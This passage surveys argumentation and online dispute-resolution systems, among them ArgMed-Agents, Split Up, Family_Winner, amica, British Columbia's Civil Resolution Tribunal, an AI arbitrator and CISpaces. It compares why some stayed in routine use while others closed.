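ArgMed-Agents, published by Shengxin Hong and colleagues in 2024, gets its medical knowledge from a language model. One agent proposes a treatment and another asks critical questions about it, such as whether it has harmful side effects or whether a better treatment exists. Their answers form an argument graph, and a solver selects a set of arguments that are consistent with each other. Hong and colleagues reported that the system gave more correct answers than the same models did when prompted directly or asked to reason step by step. But they tested it on written medical questions with known answers, which leave out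 the patient's wishes and the disagreements among staff that make real decisions hard.

Vasileiou and colleagues see such systems as a step towards recommendations that a doctor can negotiate, for example by adding the argument that the patient has a condition that rules out the recommended drug. They also point out that patients' and doctors' trust in an explanation depends partly on its format, so a correct graph may not persuade them.

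### Family law and online disputes

Australian researchers began building systems to help separating couples in the 1990s. John Zeleznikow, Andrew Stranieri and colleagues developed Split Up, which predicts what percentage of a couple's property a judge would award to each partner. It uses 94 factors, arranged so that the conclusion of one argument becomes a premise of the next. The researchers drew on the knowledge of family lawyers and 103 past judgments. Split Up can show which conclusions led to its prediction, unlike a statistical model that predicts only the percentages. Couples can use the prediction as a starting point for their own talks.

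Emilia Bellucci and Zeleznikow's Family_Winner left out the legal arguments and looked for trades. Each partner divides 100 points among the things in dispute. In a simplified version, the result might be:

| Item | Her points | His points | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 60 | 45 | Her |
| Pension | 25 | 40 | Him |
| Car | 15 | 15 | Him |

She gets 60 of her points and he gets 55 of his, so both receive more than half of what they value. The actual program also adjusts the remaining points after each allocation to compensate whoever lost the last item.

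Lawyers who assessed Family_Winner liked its trades but objected that it didn't take justice into account. A parent who will care for the children may be entitled to a larger share, regardless of how the two partners distribute their points. In a later version, a mediator first sets the percentage each partner should receive, and the program then looks for trades that produce that split. This is sensible because the law determines the size of each share, leaving the couple's preferences to determine only which items go into it.

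Australia's legal aid commissions have offered a related public service, amica, since 2020. Couples answer questions about their property and circumstances, and the program suggests a division based on legal principles and on what similar couples have agreed to. The couple can accept this division or negotiate a different one. The service is meant for couples on reasonably good terms and isn't suitable where there has been family violence, because a frightened partner may accept an unfair division.

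British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016, first for disputes in apartment buildings and then for small claims. People answer questions about their problem in an online guide, written with legal experts, which suggests steps such as sending a letter to the other side. If those steps fail, the parties can negotiate online, then get help from a case manager. A tribunal member decides any remaining issues. Courts can enforce these decisions, and the parties can turn a settlement into an enforceable order.

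The European Union's platform for consumer disputes passed complaints to traders, who could ignore them. According to EU lawmakers, only about 2% of complaints received a positive response from the trader, so only around 200 cases a year reached dispute resolution bodies across the EU. Most traders never joined the discussion, so better arguments would not have saved the platform, which the EU closed in July 2025.

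A service that works can also close for lack of money. Rechtwijzer, a Dutch platform, helped separating couples make a joint plan, which a lawyer then reviewed. It closed in 2017 because it couldn't support itself, and a successor took over the idea.

Language models have been used in formal dispute resolution since November 2025, when the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The program summarises each side's claims and lets the parties correct its summary before it drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award. In Polberg and Hunter's experiment, readers of the same dialogue identified different attacks between the arguments. The correction step addresses this problem by having the people who made the arguments check the program's reading of them. However, the parties have agreed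 only to be bound by the outcome, which one of them will usually dislike.

### Intelligence analysis with CISpaces

Alice Toniolo and colleagues presented CISpaces in 2015, as part of a research programme funded by the British and American defence ministries. CISpaces helps analysts work out together what explains a set of reports. For example, if many people in a town fall ill, one analyst might think the water is contaminated, because the patients' symptoms fit a waterborne disease. Another might think the cause is food from a market, because most of the patients shopped there.

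The analysts place these claims on a shared screen and link them to the evidence. The program recognises common types of argument and offers critical questions about them, such as whether something else could have caused the symptoms. It then calculates the preferred extensions of the graph, each of which is a possible explanation that the analysts can defend. It also records the source of each piece of information, so if three reports of bad water all go back to one newspaper article, the analysts can see that the reports share a single source.

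Intelligence analysts already had a simpler method, a table with the competing explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The table makes it easy to see which explanation conflicts with the most evidence, but it has no natural place for an argument about the evidence itself, such as a reason to doubt the newspaper. CISpaces adds a place for such arguments but requires more work from the analysts, who supply nearly all the knowledge.

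A later version, funded by the British defence ministry's research laboratory, added tools that extract claims from social media and draft a report. In an evaluation published in 2023, professional analysts saw potential in the approach. Their opinions are better evidence than a simulation, but they don't show that analysts reach more accurate conclusions with the program. It is not publicly known whether any agency uses the program routinely.

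### Electricity, water and privacy

*Negotiation and Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lopes, 2014) includes work by Tiago Pinto and colleagues on coalitions in electricity markets. A small wind farm may be too unpredictable to sell power on its own, but a group of producers can balance one another's output. In this work, agents negotiate who joins a coalition and on what terms, and the researchers tested such markets in a simulator. Real electricity exchanges mostly use auctions, but giving reasons can matter inside a coalition, for example when members dispute who caused a shortfall.

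Researchers in Valencia and Barcelona designed mWater, a simulated market in which Spanish irrigators trade water rights. A sale can affect people outside the deal, such as a farmer downstream, so the system includes a procedure for objections. Policymakers could use the simulation to test rules before applying them to a real river. The authorities that control the water would decide whether to adopt the market.

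Photos on social networks raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, because one person uploads a picture that shows several people. Nadin Kökciyan and colleagues gave each user an agent that argues from the user's privacy preferences. One agent might object that the photo reveals where its user was on a working day, and another might reply that the user has already posted the location. Francesca Mosca and Jose Such later designed an agent that also considers users' values and explains its recommendation, and tested it in simulations and with people. A simpler method is to let anyone in a photo veto it. This protects privacy better but blocks photos that most of the group want to share, including some that the objector might have accepted with a smaller audience. Both methods depend on the network applying the result.

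### What the systems in use have in common

The systems in routine use have a narrow scope. The Canadian tribunal started with one kind of dispute and added others later, and amica excludes couples whose separation involves violence. The helpdesk agents handled faults in services that one company supported. ArguGRID, by contrast, was meant for any sector where people trade goods or services online, so no particular buyer had reason to maintain the knowledge it needed.

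Helpdesk and court systems could draw on existing records, since helpdesks store each fault with its solution and courts publish judgments with reasons. Transplant teams, however, had guidelines but little evidence about discarded organs, and an intelligence analyst may face an event with no close precedent. A program that learns from past settlements can also repeat whatever was unfair about them.

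In the helpdesk and Canadian systems, somebody could put the result into effect. The company could tell its technicians to try a solution, and a claimant can take an order to court. The EU platform had no equivalent. It failed despite its public mandate, large potential market and simple process, because traders could refuse to take part without penalty.

Finally, it was clear who was responsible for the decision. A tribunal member signs the ruling in British Columbia, and a human arbitrator issues the award in construction cases. In medicine, the doctor remains responsible for treatment, so a recommendation is useful only if the doctor has time to check it. Software that recommends treatment for individual patients may also need approval as a medical device, which is expensive for a research group.

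These cases are too few and too different to show which condition matters most. The public services also had steady funding, while many of the prototypes came from research projects that ended after three or four years and never had to run a service. Formal argument doesn't explain the difference, because none of the services in routine use needs to calculate an extension. They mostly ask people questions, suggest a settlement and hand any remaining disagreement to a person.
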